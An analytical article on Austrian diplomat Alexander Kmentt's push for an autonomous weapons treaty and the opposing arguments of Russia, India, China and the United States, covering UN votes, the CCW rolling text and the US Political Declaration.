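# Alexander Kmentt and the major military powers that oppose an autonomous weapons treaty

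## Alexander Kmentt and the treaty Austria wants

Alexander Kmentt is an Austrian diplomat and the official most closely identified with the campaign for a treaty on autonomous weapons. Once a person activates them, these weapons select and engage targets without further human action. Austria wants a legally binding treaty that bans some of them and regulates the rest. Large majorities at the United Nations have voted for the resolutions Austria has sponsored on the subject. But several of the strongest military powers do not want such a treaty, and in November 2026 a conference in Geneva closed without a mandate to negotiate one, as Ziegler reported in *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (2026).

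Kmentt worked on nuclear disarmament before he turned to autonomous weapons. He headed the disarmament department of the Austrian foreign ministry from 2011 to 2016. In December 2014 he organised a conference in Vienna on the humanitarian impact of nuclear weapons, and he developed what became the Humanitarian Pledge, which 135 states formally supported. The European Leadership Network, in its profile *Alexander Kmentt*, credits the pledge with helping to bring about the Treaty on the Prohibition of Nuclear Weapons, which no nuclear-armed state has joined, and counts him among that treaty's architects. After a posting to the European Union in Brussels and a sabbatical at King's College London, he returned to head the disarmament department in 2021, and in June 2022 he presided over the first meeting of the treaty's parties. According to UN Geneva's *New Permanent Representative of Austria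 Presents Credentials to the Director-General* (2025), he became Austria's ambassador to the UN in Geneva in December 2025. States hold their main talks on autonomous weapons in that city.

While Kmentt was still disarmament director, his ministry held what was then the largest meeting on autonomous weapons outside the UN. More than 1,000 people, including delegates from 144 states, came to Vienna on 29 and 30 April 2024. The foreign minister, Alexander Schallenberg, chaired the conference and called the present "the Oppenheimer moment of our generation". Reaching Critical Will's *Statements from the 2024 Vienna Conference on Autonomous Weapon Systems* lists Kmentt as co-moderator of a panel on relations between people and technology and as a speaker at the closing session. His colleague Andreas Bilgeri writes in Ethik und Militär's *Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2024) that Kmentt also read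 out the chair's summary.

Austria issued that summary as host. Stop Killer Robots' *Vienna conference affirms commitment to new international law* quotes the summary's central sentence, "Human control must prevail in the use of force", and its description of the targeting of people as "a most pressing ethical issue". Human Rights Watch's *Resounding Support for a ‘Killer Robots’ Treaty* (2024) reproduces the passage committing Austria to work for "an international legal instrument". Forty states had endorsed the summary by the start of 2025, just over a quarter of the number that attended.

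Every party in Austria's parliament supports the policy. Parliament adopted an all-party motion for a binding instrument in April 2024, and on 30 November 2026, nine days after the Geneva conference failed, all the parties on its foreign affairs committee again backed a ban, as APA-OTS reported in *Österreich fordert Verbot autonomer Waffensysteme und Freilassung politischer Gefangener in Belarus* (2026).

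### Two forums

States discuss autonomous weapons mainly in two forums, which make decisions very differently. The older is the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a treaty with 128 parties that restricts particular weapons through added protocols. Its parties decide by consensus, so any one of them can block a decision. The convention's main attraction is that its parties include all the major military powers. According to Netherlands and You's *IC LAWS UNGA Resolution 79/62*, a Dutch government briefing, this is an important difference from some other weapons treaties.

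The CCW parties began discussing autonomous weapons in 2014, and a group of governmental experts has done the work since 2017. In 2019 the parties agreed on 11 guiding principles, including that the law of armed conflict applies in full to these weapons and that people remain responsible for using them. In 2023 they told the group to draft "a set of elements of an instrument, without prejudging its nature", which left open whether the instrument would be legally binding. The group's Dutch chair, Robert in den Bosch, collected the possible rules in a running draft known as the rolling text. The parties needed another consensus decision, at their Review Conference in November 2026, to begin negotiating a treaty from the draft. Løvold reported in *Russia and the United States block legal rules on AI weapons* (2026) that Russia refused to accept the word "negotiate" at the conference.

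The UN General Assembly, by contrast, decides by majority vote (two thirds on important questions), and each member state has one vote and no veto. A draft resolution on disarmament goes first to the Assembly's First Committee and then to the full Assembly, and the two counts can differ. Austria's first resolution, in 2023, won 164 votes in the committee and 152 in the Assembly. Such resolutions do not oblige any state to give up a weapon, but the Assembly can use them to commission a report, convene consultations or open treaty negotiations, as it did for the nuclear ban. Austria has so far used the milder options. Through Austria's resolutions, the Assembly asked the Secretary-General in 2023 to collect states' views, it set up informal consultations in 2024, and in 2025 it called on the expert group to finish its draft.

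In support of running both tracks, Kmentt (2026), in *Autonomous Weapons Systems Mini-Symposium*, told the ASEAN Regional Forum, a security dialogue centred on Southeast Asia, in April 2026 that the resolutions "democratize" the discussion, because many states, especially in that region, have not joined the CCW or cannot afford to follow its meetings. Kmentt (2025) was blunter in *Geopolitics and the Regulation of Autonomous Weapons Systems*, writing that a few states had promoted the CCW as the venue in 2016 because they knew they could exploit its working method to block progress. Arms Control Today published that article with a note that the views were his own and not necessarily his government's.

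Many in Vienna shared his preference for using the Assembly as well, but it was far from universal. In *Strong Support at Conference for 'Killer Robot' Regulation* (2024), Klare listed Germany, Egypt and Pakistan among the states that wanted treaty negotiations, and Australia, Japan, the United Kingdom and the United States among those that considered the CCW the most appropriate forum.

### What the two-tier approach would ban and what it would allow

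Kmentt and Austria favour the two-tier approach, which would prohibit autonomous weapons that nobody can use lawfully and regulate the rest. Lawful use here means use that complies with international humanitarian law, the law of armed conflict, which requires fighters to distinguish civilians from combatants, keep civilian harm proportionate to the military gain and take precautions in attack.

A rule of this kind needs a definition, and in early 2025 Kmentt wrote that states had not agreed on one. In September 2026 nearly 130 countries agreed on a text defining the weapons, according to the AFP report in Geo News' *UN agrees text on lethal autonomous weapons* (2026). The definition in the December 2025 draft, GGE on LAWS's *Rolling text* (2025), covers a system that can "identify, select, and engage a target" without an operator's intervention in those tasks. A weapon counts even if a person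 has set the target's parameters beforehand, and even if it can be used without killing. Austria's 2024 submission to the Secretary-General would drop the word "lethal" from the UN's usual term, since humanitarian law protects civilians against injury as well as death.

Suppose an artillery unit launches a loitering munition, a small drone that circles until it finds a target, against enemy air-defence radars. The commander sets it to search a ten-kilometre square for thirty minutes, attack only signals matching one model of military radar, strike once, and destroy itself if it finds nothing. Nobody picks the individual radar, so the munition is autonomous. But the commander knows what sort of object it will hit, roughly where and by when, and can check beforehand whether civilians are likely to be nearby. Under the December 2025 draft, this weapon belongs in the regulated tier. The commander's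 settings match almost all the limits that the GGE on LAWS listed there: types of target, duration, geographical scope, number of engagements, and a means of deactivation or self-destruction.

Suppose the same unit then releases a second drone over a contested town with the instruction to destroy enemy forces, and the drone's software keeps revising its model of what an enemy looks like during the flight. The operator cannot predict whether it will attack a tank, an ambulance or a man with a shovel, and so cannot limit its effects. This use falls in the prohibited tier because the draft prohibits using a system whose effects in attack people cannot anticipate and limit as humanitarian law requires. If nobody could use the drone lawfully in any setting, the ban would apply in all circumstances, and states would also have to refrain from making or transferring it.

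Which tier applies therefore depends on the circumstances as much as on the weapon. If the unit sent the radar-hunting munition over a large city with no perimeter or time limit, that use could be prohibited. The bans are also worded more strongly than the operating limits. They open with "It is prohibited", while the list of operating limits opens with "States should", which is much weaker than "shall" in treaty drafting.

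States disagree most about how much human control to require. Austria asks for "meaningful human control", by which it means that operators understand how the weapon functions, assess the setting in which they will use it, and then limit the time, area, targets and number of strikes as the weapon and setting require. The draft has "context-appropriate human judgement and control". Kmentt conceded that states still disagreed about how much predictability and understanding is enough, and added that a small group would prefer to set no limits.

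### Kmentt's case for new law

His first argument is that humanitarian law is built around human decisions. To judge whether the civilian harm from a strike is proportionate, somebody has to weigh it against the expected military gain, in that place and at that moment. Kmentt argued that nobody can make that judgement if the operator does not understand the system, cannot reliably predict it or cannot confine it. In April 2026 he described the expert group's draft as a translation of the law's principles into the conditions of autonomous warfare.

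The word "translation" leaves room for the main objection, which is that existing law is enough. Russia and the United States hold this view, as Reuters reported in March 2026 in a story carried by ThePrint. An indiscriminate attack is already illegal, whatever weapon is used. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), which supports a treaty, accepts part of this objection. It wrote in its *Working Paper Submitted to the CCW Group of Governmental Experts* (2026) that the ban on unpredictable systems reflects the existing prohibition and puts it into operation. On this first ground, then, the case for new law is mostly that it would be more precise. A duty to limit area, duration and targets gives a commander more guidance than a general duty to avoid indiscriminate attacks.

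Accountability is the second ground. If the drone over the town kills a family, its operator did not choose them and could not have foreseen their deaths, and its programmer had never heard of the town. Bilgeri, in *Ethik und Militär*, asked how people can answer for an algorithm whose actions they cannot sufficiently understand or predict. One reply is that whoever launches a weapon stays responsible for what it does. The lawyer León Castellanos-Jankiewicz, in *AI Is Killing Autonomously. Time for New Rules* (2026), finds this weak because international criminal law requires intent tied to a specific attack. Austria would address the problem before launch by requiring those who authorise force to be able to explain and predict its foreseeable effects. That should work where commanders comply, but it helps less in the case that worries Castellanos-Jankiewicz, where jamming cuts the link to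 the drone and nobody can later reconstruct what it detected.

Kmentt's third argument concerns dignity. Letting an algorithm pick individuals to kill, he wrote, risks dehumanising the use of force, and software that sorts people into groups may carry biases from its training data into the choice of whom to attack. Better engineering might reduce the bias and make systems more predictable, which would weaken his first two arguments. The dignity objection would remain, because it applies even to a machine that never errs. But it rests on a moral premise, and a government that does not share that premise has little reason to accept it.

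The remaining grounds concern security. A state that risks fewer of its own soldiers may resort to force more readily, and opposing systems that react to each other at machine speed may escalate a clash before anyone can stop it. Kmentt told the ASEAN meeting that autonomous weapons, unlike weapons of mass destruction, are "marketed and sold at relatively low prices" and will spread easily, including to armed groups. He offered no figures for these forecasts. A treaty binds only states, and in the 2025 article he acknowledged that controlling the spread would take political and technical measures as well as legal ones.

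### What the draft would leave out

By Kmentt's own account, the two-tier text would meet only some of these concerns. He wrote that even if the expert group did everything its mandate asked, it would probably deal with only the challenges of humanitarian law. He named two large omissions: weapons aimed at people, and the proper limits on autonomous systems in policing and border security. In April 2026 he added that the talks left out proliferation, peace and security, and international criminal law.

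Austria would prohibit systems that select and engage persons in a manner that violates human dignity, a ban missing from the draft before the expert group in the summer of 2026. It would also prohibit systems that people cannot explain, predict or control. The ICRC asked for a ban on weapons that target people too, on more practical grounds than Kmentt's. It found it hard to envisage realistic combat in which such a weapon would not run a significant risk of attacking civilians, or soldiers who were wounded or trying to surrender. It also objected that the drafters had removed an earlier restriction to "military objectives by nature", such as tanks, warships and military radars. A civilian bus, by contrast, is a lawful target only while it is carrying troops, and an autonomous weapon may reach it after they have left.

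Policing is harder to fit into the CCW because the convention deals with armed conflict. Human rights law lets police use force only when it is absolutely necessary and as a last resort, a much stricter test than the one soldiers face in battle. The ICRC fears that weapons built to find people on a battlefield will be used in law enforcement. This is why Austria insists on taking the subject to the General Assembly and the Human Rights Council as well.

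Kmentt nonetheless urged states to negotiate on the basis of the draft, despite its gaps. Campaigners took the same position. Human Rights Watch's *UN Talks on Killer Robots ends with Calls for Negotiations Growing* (2026) describes the report the group adopted that September as falling short of the progress made during the talks but providing a sufficient foundation for negotiations.

### Autonomous attacks in Ukraine

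The case for a treaty is urgent if autonomous weapons are already coming into use. Kmentt wrote in early 2025 that Ukraine and Gaza offered early examples of the shift to such weapons and that widespread adoption appeared imminent. By April 2026 he was calling them a reality. Two incidents in Ukraine bear on this claim, but the evidence for them is uneven.

The first became public only in June 2026. Alexander Kokhanovskyy, a Ukrainian drone maker, told New Scientist that in 2024 Ukrainian forces had sent ten quadcopters to the front in a fully autonomous "Terminator mode", set to destroy whatever they found in a defined area. Human-piloted drones flew over afterwards, and the Ukrainians inferred from their footage that the ten had hit "a couple of soldiers, one truck", according to Tom's Hardware's *Ukraine used 10 AI-controlled Terminator drones to kill Russian soldiers* (2026). The account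 comes from one man in the industry, and Small Wars Journal's *Fully Autonomous Drones Reportedly Kill in Ukraine* (2026) treats the test as unconfirmed. The test was also a one-off. Ukraine's rules bar fully autonomous targeting at the final stage, a restriction Kokhanovskyy would like changed, as Small Wars Journal noted.

The second incident seems better documented, though Castellanos-Jankiewicz reports it secondhand in an opinion piece. In July 2026 a Russian drone killed three civilians in Zaporizhzhia. Forensic analysis showed that it had no link to an operator and steered itself with a commercially available Nvidia chip. Its operators had programmed it to destroy propane tanks at a petrol station, but it failed to clear a building and exploded near people sheltering.

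The two reports make it likely that both armies have used weapons that meet the definition, but two incidents are too few to confirm Kmentt's forecast that widespread adoption was imminent. Fuel tanks at a petrol station, like those in the Zaporizhzhia case, are not military objectives by nature, so the restriction that the draft omits and the ICRC wants restored would have ruled them out as a target for an autonomous weapon. Without it, the legality of the attack would depend largely on whether the Ukrainian army was using the station at the time, which a drone with no link to its operators would struggle to check.

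## Russia and India: their votes against the UN resolutions and their reasons

Austria has brought four resolutions on autonomous weapons to the General Assembly, one every autumn since 2023. None of them is a treaty or gives any body a mandate to negotiate one, so a government could vote for a resolution while opposing a treaty, as the United States did in 2023.

The first, resolution 78/241, asked the Secretary-General to collect states' views and report on them within a year. It also asked him to invite contributions from the ICRC, civil society, scientists and industry, according to CADE's *UN First Committee adopts draft resolution on lethal autonomous weapons*. Seventy-three states sent him submissions. The second, resolution 79/62, set up two days of informal consultations in New York in May 2025, which 96 states attended. This was the first UN-mandated meeting on the subject at UN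 headquarters, according to *Artificial intelligence and international peace and security* (Bruun, Palayer and Boulanin, 2026), a chapter in the yearbook of the Stockholm peace research institute SIPRI.

The third resolution came closest to calling for a treaty. Its draft, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2025), noted the Secretary-General's calls to start negotiating one, but only called on the CCW parties to work towards completing the expert group's text "with a view to future negotiations". That phrase sets no date for negotiations and does not oblige states to begin them. The resolution also scheduled no new meeting and only encouraged states to hold further exchanges. The First Committee backed the fourth resolution in October 2026, a few weeks before the Geneva Review Conference, with 163 votes in favour, according to Stop Killer Robots' *163 states support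 UNGA resolution on autonomous weapons*.

The counts below list votes for, votes against and abstentions, in that order. Individual states' votes are from the committee in 2023 and from the full Assembly in 2024 and 2025.

| Year | First Committee | Full Assembly | Russia | India | United States | China | Israel |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2023 | 164–5–8 | 152 for | Against | Against | For | Abstained | Abstained |
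| 2024 | 161–3–13 | 166–3–15 | Against | Not against | For | Not against | Abstained |
| 2025 | 156–5–8 | 164–6–7 | Against | For, or did not vote | Against | Abstained | Against |
| 2026 | 163 for | – | – | – | – | – | – |

The committee counts for 2024 and 2025 come from Stop Killer Robots' *161 states vote against the machine at the UN General Assembly* (2024) and Stop Killer Robots (2025). The Assembly count for 2024 comes from the official voting record, the UN General Assembly's *Lethal autonomous weapons systems* (2024).

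Support has changed little in either the committee or the Assembly since 2024, and some of the change reflects which states were present to vote. In 2024, the Assembly's total was higher than the committee's because Botswana, the Central African Republic, Congo, Eswatini and Grenada recorded votes in favour, according to the forum post *166 States Vote to Adopt Lethal Autonomous Weapons Resolution at the UNGA*. Support for negotiating is much lower. By September 2026, just over 70 states accepted the expert group's text as a basis for negotiations, according to Automated Decision Research's *Over 70 states now support elements work at CCW GGE* (2026). That was well above the 42 that had joined a Brazilian statement to that effect a year earlier, but less than half the number that voted for the resolution in October.

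India stopped voting against the resolutions after 2023. In that year's committee vote, it was one of five opponents, with Belarus, Mali, Niger and Russia. In 2024, only Belarus, North Korea and Russia voted against. For December 2025, the United Nations' *General Assembly Adopts More Than 60 Resolutions, Decisions of Its First Committee* lists six opponents and seven abstainers. India is not among them, so it either voted in favour or was one of the 16 members that cast no vote. But when the Review Conference opened on 16 November 2026, the Austrian newspaper Heute's *Diese vier Staaten blockieren Killerroboter-Verbot* (2026) still counted India, with Russia, the United States and Israel, among the states opposing binding rules.

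### Russia's case

Russia's delegate explained his country's opposition just before the committee voted on 1 November 2023, and the verbatim record contains his full statement (United Nations, 2023). He called the expert group "the only and best forum" for the subject. He argued that it includes all the key states that do research and practical work on these weapons, and that it strikes a reasonable balance between humanitarian concerns and legitimate defence interests. He objected more to the damage he thought a second track would do to the group's work than to the duplication. In his view, the sponsors meant to undermine the group by moving the subject to the United Nations, and would only divide states.

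A preference for the CCW cannot fully explain a vote against the resolution. Australia, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United States also told the committee that the CCW was the right place for the talks, but they voted in favour. South Africa disliked the request for a report because of its cost and because work was already under way in Geneva. It abstained on that paragraph but voted for the resolution.

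Russia's position on forums also looks less principled beside another of its votes that morning. It was the only state to oppose a resolution on the Convention on Cluster Munitions, the 2008 ban on weapons that scatter small bomblets. Its delegate complained that states had prepared that treaty hastily and outside the framework of the United Nations, yet Russia also objected to moving autonomous weapons to the UN General Assembly. Russia has a veto in the CCW, but not in the General Assembly or in the process behind the cluster munitions ban.

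Russia's delegate told the committee that international law applies fully to autonomous weapons and "does not need to be updated". Russia opposed any binding treaty and any moratorium on developing or using the weapons. Its position went further than that of the United States and Australia, which said that the time was not right to negotiate and that states should first clarify how existing law applies. Russia offered only to discuss how to apply existing law, inside the expert group.

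Russia also defended the weapons. Its delegate argued that they can outperform human operators by making errors less likely, and that they are useful in defence, against terrorists and against mines. He considered the resolution one-sided because it dwelt on risks. His argument has some merit, since a system that reliably recognises a radar may well hit fewer wrong targets than a tired soldier. But Russia also voted against the 2025 resolution, which included the point that new technologies could help to protect civilians in some circumstances.

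Russia and Kmentt disagree outright on ethics. Kmentt invokes the Martens clause, a provision of humanitarian law under which, as he puts it, the public conscience should guide what is acceptable in war. Russia's delegate answered that there was no reason to treat humanity, public conscience or human rights as the "absolute and sole condition" for banning a weapon. The delegate was rebutting a stronger claim than Kmentt makes, because Kmentt also bases his case on humanitarian law and security.

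The committee also voted separately on eleven paragraphs. Russia abstained on the request for a report on states' views. It voted against the paragraph inviting views from sources other than governments and against the one putting the subject on the next year's agenda. Only Belarus and Mali joined it in voting against those two paragraphs.

Unlike Iran, Türkiye and China, Russia did not tell the committee that the lack of an agreed definition was an obstacle.

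### India's objections

India voted against the same resolution but opposed different paragraphs. It abstained on all four operative paragraphs, including the two that Russia opposed. It was the only state to vote against two paragraphs of the preamble, on which Russia abstained. The first affirmed that international law, including humanitarian and human rights law, applies to autonomous weapons. The second expressed concern about an arms race and proliferation. India had joined the 2019 consensus that humanitarian law applies in full, and it also opposed a separate paragraph on human rights, so it probably objected to the first paragraph's reference to human rights law. Its vote against the second is harder to explain, because India supported a paragraph acknowledging that military AI and autonomy raise serious humanitarian, legal and security concerns.

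India's remarks on landmines at that meeting help to explain why it values the CCW. Its delegate praised the convention's mines protocol for taking account of "the legitimate defence requirements of States, especially those with long borders". India has joined that protocol, which restricts mines, but abstained on the resolution supporting the treaty that bans them. The delegate also said that India was keeping the Arms Trade Treaty under review in light of its defence, security and foreign policy interests. If India thinks about autonomous weapons in the same way, it could accept CCW limits that allow for military need but would resist a ban that other states wrote outside the convention.

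Long borders do not determine how a state votes on autonomous weapons, though. Pakistan made almost the same argument about borders to justify keeping its landmines, but it voted for every paragraph of the autonomous weapons resolution and wants a new CCW protocol with prohibitions and regulations.

Bruun and colleagues record that India raised more technical points in the expert group's 2025 meetings. India wanted the definition to cover only weapons that identify, select and engage targets, because identifying a target is essential to telling soldiers from civilians. On this view, a definition without the word "identify" could include guided missiles. India also had reservations about the draft's requirement for "context-appropriate human judgement and control". India and Israel asked whether the phrase would leave states unsure if they needed such control at every stage, from design to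 use.

Drafters can work on these objections, and they worked on one by including the word "identify" in the December 2025 draft. They have much less to offer Russia, which believes the law needs no updating. The 2025 resolution may also have been easier for India to accept than the first, since it sent the work back to the CCW and called for more states to join the convention.

### China's position

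China abstained in 2023 and again in 2025. It told the committee in 2023 that it supports a binding treaty to prohibit fully autonomous weapons "when the conditions are right", after states agree on what those weapons are. It objected that new discussions in the Assembly would harm the CCW process and that the resolution's sponsors had blurred the difference between autonomous weapons and lethal ones. The second objection matters because China would ban so little. In a 2018 position paper for the expert group, it described the weapons it had in mind as lethal, free of human control throughout their task, impossible to stop once started, indiscriminate in effect and able to learn in ways that exceed human expectations. Few armies would want such a weapon, so China can endorse a treaty in principle without giving up much. The radar-hunting munition described earlier, with its fixed search area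 and time limit, would fall well outside the ban, and so would nearly everything now on the market.

### The argument over definitions

The objection that states have not agreed on what they are regulating is reasonable. Türkiye told the committee that a binding document without an agreed definition would not serve its purpose and "might be open to abuse". Before signing a treaty, a state that builds air-defence systems would want to know whether it covers them.

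States in Geneva disagreed mainly over two words, "lethal" and "identify". China, Israel, Russia and the United States insisted on keeping "lethal", pointing out that it is in the expert group's mandate and title. Most states wanted to drop it, arguing that lethality depends on how someone uses a weapon and that the word could exempt systems that injure people or destroy property. India wanted to include "identify", as did Japan and Singapore. New Zealand, Panama, Switzerland and the United Kingdom thought that selecting a target already includes identifying it, and that the extra word might make the group's work too narrow. Bruun and colleagues attribute both disputes to each state's interest in how many weapons a future instrument would cover.

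Some supporters of a treaty dismiss the objection. Anthony Aguirre, who heads the Future of Life Institute, a non-profit concerned with risks from powerful technologies, called it an excuse for inaction at the 2024 Vienna conference. He pointed out that the biological weapons treaty has no precise definitions, as Computer Weekly's *Global majority united on multilateral regulation of AI weapons* (2024) reported. The comparison is only partly convincing, because states that give up biological weapons altogether can tolerate an imprecise definition more easily than states that mean to keep most autonomous weapons and ban a few.

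The December 2025 draft was a compromise. It included the word "identify", as India wanted, and was not limited to weapons that kill, as most states wanted. So many countries agreed on a definition in September 2026 that the lack of one can hardly explain why negotiations did not begin two months later.

### Kmentt's reply on the choice of forum

Kmentt answered the argument about forum partly by questioning the motives behind it. He charged that a few states had steered the subject to the CCW because they could block it there, but he named none of them and cited no document, so the charge remains an informed insider's judgement. He was more specific about what followed, writing that Russia used procedural tactics to delay discussions and rejected progressive proposals and any expression of urgency in the group's reports. He added that other states developing the weapons had shown little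 interest in negotiating a binding agreement. Still, preferring the CCW does not prove bad faith, because most states prefer it, including many that want a treaty.

The New York consultations support Kmentt's other points, that the resolutions "democratize" the subject and widen it beyond humanitarian law. Many countries of the Global South are absent from the expert group, he noted, but every UN member could attend in New York. Many participants there welcomed the chance to discuss policing and the spread of the weapons to armed groups. The two days of consultations therefore hardly duplicated the expert group's work. They do not seem to have damaged the group either, since its chair briefed the New York meeting and the group later adopted a report in 2026.

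Russia's suspicion had some basis, however. At the Vienna conference Aguirre called the CCW process "a dead end" and said that states should negotiate the treaty in the General Assembly. Kmentt regretted in 2025 that there was not yet "a sufficient partnership" for taking up the subject elsewhere. The Assembly track supplements the CCW, but it could also let states move negotiations out of it. A state that wants no treaty has good reason to oppose both uses.

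The counterargument is that rules made without the states that have the weapons may not bind the states that matter. This is legally correct, since a treaty binds only the states that join it. Kmentt accepts that many governments, including Western ones, hesitate to take on limits that their competitors might ignore. He answers that waiting for everyone means tolerating systems that these same governments believe would violate humanitarian law. The ICRC's president, Mirjana Spoljaric Egger, argued in Vienna that the treaties on mines and chemical weapons save lives even though some states never ratified them.

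Neither answer shows that a treaty would restrain Russia. But the counter-reply assumes that the CCW offers a treaty that would, and so far the CCW has not produced one. The major powers all took part in the November 2026 talks, and the agreement they accepted left open whether any future measures would be legally binding, as CNA's *Nations at UN talks on AI killer robots agree to more talks* (2026) reported. If Russia continues to hold that the law needs no updating, moving the talks back to the CCW, its preferred forum, will not get it to join a treaty.

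## The United States and the preference for non-binding principles

Both the United States and Russia argue that the law of armed conflict already covers autonomous weapons. Unlike Russia, the United States has spent years spelling out what that law requires of armies that use them, and it has asked other states to endorse the result. It has consistently resisted a treaty and, since 2025, some of the weaker alternatives as well.

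### What the Political Declaration asks of its endorsers

The broadest American proposal is the Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy, launched in The Hague in February 2023. Steene and Jenks (2023) printed the full text with a commentary in *The Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy*. Steene, a Pentagon policy adviser, had helped to develop the declaration.

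The declaration contains ten measures, all phrased as things that "States should" do. Under these measures, militaries should take steps, such as legal reviews, to ensure that they use AI lawfully. Senior officials should oversee the development and deployment of the most consequential systems, and militaries should try to minimise unintended bias. Each system should have a well-defined use and be tested for that use throughout its life. Militaries should train the people who use or approve a system to understand its limits rather than simply trust its output, and should build in safeguards, such as a way to switch off a system that behaves in unintended ways. The measures cover all military AI, from payroll software to weapons. Breaking Defense (2023) reported that this breadth addressed an American worry that a treaty on weapons would ignore the dangers of faulty algorithms elsewhere in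 the armed forces.

The Declaration prohibits no weapon and, as Steene and Jenks stress, adds no legal obligation. It also provides for no outside checks. A state should make its methods and data open to audit, but only by its own defence personnel. Endorsers promise to release "appropriate information" about what they have done, and each decides for itself what is appropriate. An army that sent the second drone described earlier over a contested town to destroy enemy forces would probably fall short of the measures on defined uses and on monitoring software that keeps learning, but no other state could hold it to them.

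Thirty-two states had endorsed the Declaration by 1 November 2023, and 47 had by later that month, according to Vergun's *U.S. Endorses Responsible AI Measures for Global Militaries*. China and Russia were not on the list in DailyAI's *31 Countries endorse US guardrails for military use of AI*, and neither were Israel and Ukraine at that point.

By 2026 the Declaration seems to have become dormant. The endorsers were supposed to hold a regular dialogue from early 2024. But in *Military AI Adoption Is Outpacing Global Cooperation* (February 2026), Horowitz and Kahn refer to the Declaration's training and support for other countries as work "previously done" and suggest that another forum take over some of it. American delegates did not mention the Declaration in their statements on autonomous weapons and on military AI at the UN in the autumn of 2025. The text has no expiry date, so its commitments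 formally still apply.

Kmentt does not mention the Declaration in his 2025 article or his April 2026 speech. His criticism of states that avoid a treaty does not show what he thinks of the Declaration.

### Whether existing law is enough

The United States set out its legal case most fully in a 2024 submission to the Secretary-General. It argued that humanitarian law does not prohibit weapons that select and engage targets, and that militaries have used such weapons, including the Aegis and Patriot air-defence systems, for decades without legal controversy. It also argued that a machine does not have to judge whether an attack is proportionate, because the law places that duty on the people who use the machine.

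The United States told the Secretary-General that states should go beyond reaffirming that the law applies to autonomous weapons and set out how it applies. With Australia, Canada, Japan, Poland, South Korea and the United Kingdom, it had already given the expert group a set of Draft Articles, which follow the two-tier approach that Austria also supports. The articles rule out weapons that are designed to target civilians, whose attacks would invariably cause excessive civilian harm, or whose attacks would not be the responsibility of their commanders. Soldiers may rely on any other autonomous weapon if they do so in good faith and with due diligence. Whether that reliance is lawful may depend on how well the weapon is expected to perform, what the alternatives are and how urgent the situation is.

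Kmentt accepts that existing law applies, but says its principles "were written for humans" and need translating for autonomous warfare. In April 2026 he warned of a race to the bottom in which states undermine the law in practice. His argument is an incomplete answer to the Draft Articles, which also translate existing law. The two sides disagree about what that law requires. Bruun and colleagues record that Austria, Pakistan and the ICRC regard human judgement and control as an implicit requirement of humanitarian law. The United States regards them as useful guidance on how to comply with it.

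In Austria's view, the operator of the drone over the town breaks the law by using a weapon whose effects nobody can anticipate and limit. The Draft Articles would probably not ban the drone outright, since nobody designed it to hit civilians and its attacks would not cause excessive harm every time. The attack's legality would then depend on whether the operator showed due diligence, and an officer who had no other weapon and was about to lose a position could cite those circumstances in defence. A court might still find the attack unlawful afterwards, whereas the Geneva draft would prohibit the launch in advance.

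The United States also distrusts the word "control", because an operator who approves a machine's recommendations by reflex controls the weapon but exercises almost no judgement. Conversely, taking control away from people can serve their intentions. The submission's example is a US Air Force system that takes over an aircraft about to hit the ground and returns control to the pilot once the danger has passed. This is a good argument against requiring constant manual control, but a weaker one against Austria's proposal, which would require operators to understand the weapon and limit its use in advance.

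Kmentt has not answered the harder objection that an army ignoring the present ban on indiscriminate attacks may also ignore a more detailed one. He also names no specific weapon that existing law, properly applied, would permit but that humanitarian law ought to forbid. His clearest cases for new law, the targeting of people and the use of these weapons in policing, rest largely on dignity and human rights. But the American position is also incomplete, because states cannot "properly apply" a law together while they disagree about whether it requires human control, and more than a decade of talks has not settled the question.

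### National weapons reviews

The United States holds that each state should apply the law to its own weapons before they reach the battlefield. The Pentagon's directive on autonomous weapons requires senior officials to review these weapons before formal development and again before fielding, with some exceptions. Article 36 of Additional Protocol I to the Geneva Conventions already requires many states to review new weapons, as Human Rights Watch notes in its *Statement to CCW GGE Consultation on Lethal Autonomous Weapons Systems* (2026). The United States has not ratified that protocol, so it reviews weapons under its own policy.

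Weapons reviews have an advantage over war crimes trials because they can stop an unlawful weapon before it kills anyone. But each government reviews its own weapons according to its own reading of the law, and Article 36 does not oblige it to publish the result. A careful American reviewer and a careful Austrian reviewer could reach opposite verdicts on the same drone. A shared standard, binding or not, would reduce that risk. Kmentt does not discuss weapons reviews in either of his two texts, but his argument about unpredictable systems applies to them, because reviewers can hardly approve a weapon with confidence if they cannot tell how it will behave.

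### Precision and military advantage

The United States argues that new bans could lead to civilian deaths. In its 2024 submission, it feared that they would impede "smart" weapons and favour existing "dumb" ones that may put civilians at greater risk. It returned to the point in a working paper of 4 November 2026, which Edwards (2026) quotes at length in *US will say "no" to global ban on killer robots*. In the paper, the United States argued that autonomous functions can "reduce the risks to civilians" when used appropriately, so hampering responsible innovation would go against the CCW's humanitarian purposes.

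Some of the best American evidence comes from missile defence. The Phalanx, a rapid-firing gun that protects ships, hits incoming projectiles faster and more accurately than a human gunner could. But software can tell a missile over the sea from a civilian fairly easily, so the Phalanx's record is weak evidence of how well a drone would pick out soldiers in an inhabited town. The American argument would be much stronger with figures comparing civilian casualties from autonomous and human-aimed attacks in such places.

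Kmentt responded that the military advantage of "systems beyond human judgment and control remains unclear at best", and that many would probably see none. He noted that states had argued for their military interests in the expert group for more than ten years. He warned of "a potentially flawed confidence in technological solutions" and argued that the speed expected of these systems often means less human control.

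Kmentt acknowledges that armies want autonomy for its speed and efficiency and because it reduces the risk to their soldiers. His doubts concern weapons in the prohibited tier, whereas most of the American examples would fall in the regulated one. The Phalanx has a narrow task and a predictable kind of target. The radar-hunting munition would stay legal even though it needs no link to its operator and so could not be stopped by jamming.

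Still, Kmentt offers no evidence that uncontrolled weapons lack military value, and they might have some. A drone allowed to attack unforeseen targets could exploit an opening that a drone restricted to one model of radar would miss. It might also attack its own side's troops often enough to cancel the gain. Only testing could show which effect is larger, and the governments best placed to run the tests have little reason to publish the results.

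### Speed, revision and the states that agree

In the November 2026 paper, the United States also argued that states can adopt non-binding rules more quickly than a treaty and update them as technology and military practice change. It said a treaty would create a separate legal regime for the countries that ratified it.

Non-binding principles have advanced faster than treaty talks. The Declaration gained 47 endorsers in the year of its launch, while the CCW parties have discussed autonomous weapons since 2014 without starting negotiations. Kmentt replies that clear legal rules give "clarity and direction" to military commanders and the private sector. That supports precise rules more than binding ones, because an arms manufacturer could also learn what it should not build from the non-binding Draft Articles.

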